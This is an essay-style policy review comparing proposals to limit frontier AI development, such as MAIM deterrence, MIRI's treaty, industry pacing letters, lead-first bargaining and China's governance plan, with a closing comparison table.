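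A threat works only if the other side knows what would trigger it and the country making it can tell when that has happened. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI development lacks the clear red lines and visibility that helped nuclear deterrence. MIRI raises the same objection in *Refining MAIM* and doubts that sabotage could stop a rival's progress.

AI systems will probably take over research gradually. A laboratory might have them do a third of the work one year and most of it the next, with people still approving the final decisions. An analyst in Beijing looking at photographs of the building would see no difference between these stages. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) finds that reliable observation is harder than the deterrence strategy assumes. An essay for West Point's Modern War Institute also disputes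 the common assumption that great powers will know how far their rivals have progressed.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation by themselves would be a clear enough line. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need exact lines. American generals have never specified how destructive a cyberattack must be to make them consider a nuclear response, yet nobody has used one to take down the US power grid. The comparison is only partly convincing, because everyone would notice a national blackout, while AI systems could start designing their successors in secret.

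Hendrycks and Khoja also disagree with critics about how fast a recursion would be. David Abecassis, who helped write MIRI's treaty, has argued that one could finish in days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections are of months or years. No one has observed a full recursion, so neither estimate has been tested against one.

A laboratory may also not know whether someone sabotaged a training run, because runs sometimes fail from faulty chips or bad code. Hendrycks and Khoja say this doesn't matter, since the risk of sabotage deters whether or not the victim can identify the saboteur. But they also want early sabotage to serve as a warning that a rival has crossed a line, which works only if the rival recognises the sabotage and knows who did it.

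### RAND's objections

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), researchers at RAND, an American policy institute with close ties to the Pentagon, worry most about war. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, they doubt that a threat to attack a rival's AI sites is credible. They argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, and that a country that reached superintelligence before the attack might be able to prevent it.

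Critics also question whether the threat of sabotage would change a determined rival's decision. A country loses its programme whether it stops voluntarily or is sabotaged, so it may as well try. Suppose success is worth 100, stopping is worth 0, and successful sabotage also destroys equipment worth 10. If sabotage fails with probability q, trying is worth 100q − 10(1 − q) on average, which is positive whenever q is above about 9%. To deter the rival, sabotage would therefore have to succeed at least about 91% of the time, even though the rival has strong reason to build spare sites.

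Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage is useful even if a rival presses on, because the rival has to spend money on protection that it would otherwise spend on research, and its refusal to negotiate reveals its intentions. They add that the race to superintelligence creates the danger of escalation, with or without Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They are probably right that a frightened government would consider sabotage anyway, but it doesn't follow that announcing the threat and training to carry it out reduces the danger.

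In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr explains why he expects the pressure to accelerate to grow under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Nuclear deterrence was stable because neither superpower could disarm the other by striking first, so neither gained by hurrying. MAIM requires both sides to remain able to strike first. Each would watch the other's laboratories for signs of a breakthrough and might start a war over a misreading, in what he and his colleagues called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

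Mazarr bases his alternative on a different forecast. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no country gains control over the rest at a single moment. The United States and China could then promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, watch each other closely, and prepare their societies for AI-assisted terrorism and accidents. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also recommend making the AI industry more resilient, and they want to do so without disrupting American progress.

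Resilience would slightly reduce the pressure to race, since a country that can survive being second has less to fear from holding back. But it doesn't limit development, and Mazarr wants the United States to keep investing so that it doesn't fall far behind. He reports that neither government yet acts as if a decisive moment were close. Trump's remark that "whoever wins SI wins" suggests this could change.

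The proposals conflict over where the chips should go. MIRI's treaty would gather them in declared sites, while MAIM would leave them exposed to attack. Mazarr suggests hiding and dispersing parts of the American AI infrastructure, which would protect it from sabotage but make any later treaty harder to verify.

### Pacing the frontier

In the letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. The letter had 1,134 signatories at launch, including chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The number soon passed 1,200.

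The letter asks for less than its title may suggest. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a commentary that strongly supports the request, describes it as preparation for future coordination. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that it calls for neither a stop nor a pause. The letter sets no ceiling, date or trigger, and does not specify whether the tools would apply to defence laboratories.

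Signatories of such a letter can easily carry on as before. A company that says it would slow down if the tools existed loses nothing as long as nobody builds them. The best reply is that the missing tools are a real obstacle, because the methods for checking a rival's data centres are still unfinished.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that AI developers increasingly believe progress may soon need to slow, but that no lab can risk slowing down alone. Companies that would slow down if the others did are in a stag hunt rather than the prisoner's dilemma named in the headline.

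Amodei went further than the letter on September 12, in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed three steps:

- Outside evaluators would work inside the laboratories.
- Companies would coordinate the pace of progress across the industry.
- Governments would cooperate globally.

Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman said OpenAI would match it. Evaluators inside a laboratory could tell the public and rival laboratories how fast it was moving, but they would not slow it down. Coordination between companies would slow them down, but they would probably need the government's permission because of competition law. The third step needs governments to act.

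Amodei had already called for laws. In June, Anthropic released a legislative proposal on testing frontier models, along with an essay on the collective action Amodei said was needed. A US testing law would bind every American company, but Chinese companies only if China passed its own.

Trump rejected the September call for a slowdown. The White House accord he signed later that month includes an outside auditor, a weaker version of Amodei's first step, but no known commitment on the pace of AI development.

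Washington has slowed some companies down, though for a different purpose. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials judged its capabilities similar. These measures delayed access to finished models but did not stop anyone from training the next one. They still weaken the claim that the government cannot hold back its own companies during a race, because it did so when it thought the release itself was the security risk.

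### A lead to bargain with

Some strategists would rather gain a lead in AI before negotiating. Amodei made a well-known case for this in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, two years before he called for a slower pace. Under his plan, a coalition of democracies would build AI quickly, protect its chip supply, keep chips from its adversaries and gain military superiority. It would then offer other countries a share of the benefits if they accepted its terms. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability*, a research programme at a Washington think tank, likewise looks for ways to preserve American advantage and leverage over computing hardware.

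One proposal is for the United States to secure a lead over China by continuing to buy AI, enforcing its export controls and guarding its models against theft. Governments and armed forces already want to do most of this. A secure lead would let the United States spend more time on testing without falling behind. It could also offer access to chips in negotiations with China, which would have less reason to bargain if it were winning.

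The American lead would allow little time for a slowdown. If the United States is six months ahead and slows to half speed while China does not slow, China catches up in 12 months. If the lead is two years, Trump's more generous estimate, China catches up in four. By comparison, the INF Treaty on missiles took about seven years to negotiate. China would take longer to catch up if an American slowdown also slowed its research.

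China may also see the lead as the threat. Amodei once wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", a sentence that Hendrycks and Khoja quote as evidence of what AI companies are planning. A Chinese official who believes this would have good reason to catch up before negotiating, or to sabotage the leader. Frelinger and Mueller think that expecting an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage endangers the United States itself, because that expectation drives the all-out race.

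The United States tried to bargain from an even stronger position in 1946, when it alone had the atomic bomb. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities, and the Americans would have given up their bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, so it rejected the plan, and it tested its own bomb in 1949. Stalin might have refused any offer, but the American monopoly gave him a reason to hurry and made the American promise to disarm hard to trust.

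Supporters of negotiating from strength can point to the INF Treaty. NATO decided in 1979 to deploy new American missiles in Europe while offering talks, and the deployments, which began in 1983, probably helped persuade Moscow to give up its own missiles. But the Soviet Union already had such missiles, so NATO was matching a rival more than gaining a lead. The case therefore supports bargaining from a position the other side cannot ignore more than it supports seeking a lead the other side could never close.

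A leading country can also keep postponing the bargain, since it can find a reason to press on whether its lead is narrow or wide. RAND gives a separate reason to doubt the plan, describing scenarios in which countries that lose the race to advanced AI later pull ahead because they cope better with its accidents. If so, the lead and any concessions it could secure would be worth less than either government assumes.

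### What China proposes

China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025 at a conference in Shanghai, where Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation. The plan's 13 points cover topics including computing infrastructure, data, energy use, technical standards, safety and help for developing countries. Its safety section favours risk assessment and better ways to trace what AI systems do. The plan does not limit compute or capabilities, or address military AI.

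Most of the plan would spread AI more widely, so it would probably speed up development in many countries. The proposed organisation is also meant to spread AI. A body with broad membership might one day carry out inspections, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material, but the plan does not give the organisation that job.

A position paper that China submitted to the UN weapons talks in 2021 urged major countries not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 asked them to be prudent and responsible in researching, developing and using military AI, and he and Biden adopted similar wording in 2024. These texts mention development, but they set no numerical limits and provide for no inspections, and the PLA has continued its plans for "intelligentised" warfare.

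The 2021 paper shows that Beijing has described the pursuit of absolute advantage as itself a danger. An American offer to negotiate after securing a lasting lead is therefore unlikely to appeal to it. China has an obvious interest in making this objection while it is behind, but the objection still affects what it might sign. A shared ceiling that held both countries level would address it better than an American lead would.

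### The four approaches compared

| Proposal | Kind of limit | Verification needed | Is defence work covered? | Official support in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's treaty | Development limit: a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP and restrictions on research | Registers of chips, inspectors on site, and intelligence on secret sites | Yes, with less intrusive checks | Neither the United States nor China backs it |
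| MAIM | Development limit on bids for dominance, especially fully automated AI research | Good intelligence on rivals, ideally with inspections | Yes, as a possible target | Neither government has publicly adopted it |
| Coordinated pacing | Development limit still to be defined | Tools that engineers have yet to finish | Not specified | Trump refused a slowdown in September and promised undefined "joint guardrails" in November |
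| Lead first, bargain later | Export controls on the rival now, a shared limit later | Chip tracking now, and mutual inspection after a bargain | The leader's military work continues; a later bargain might cover it | Washington pursues the lead but has announced no plan to trade it for a development limit |
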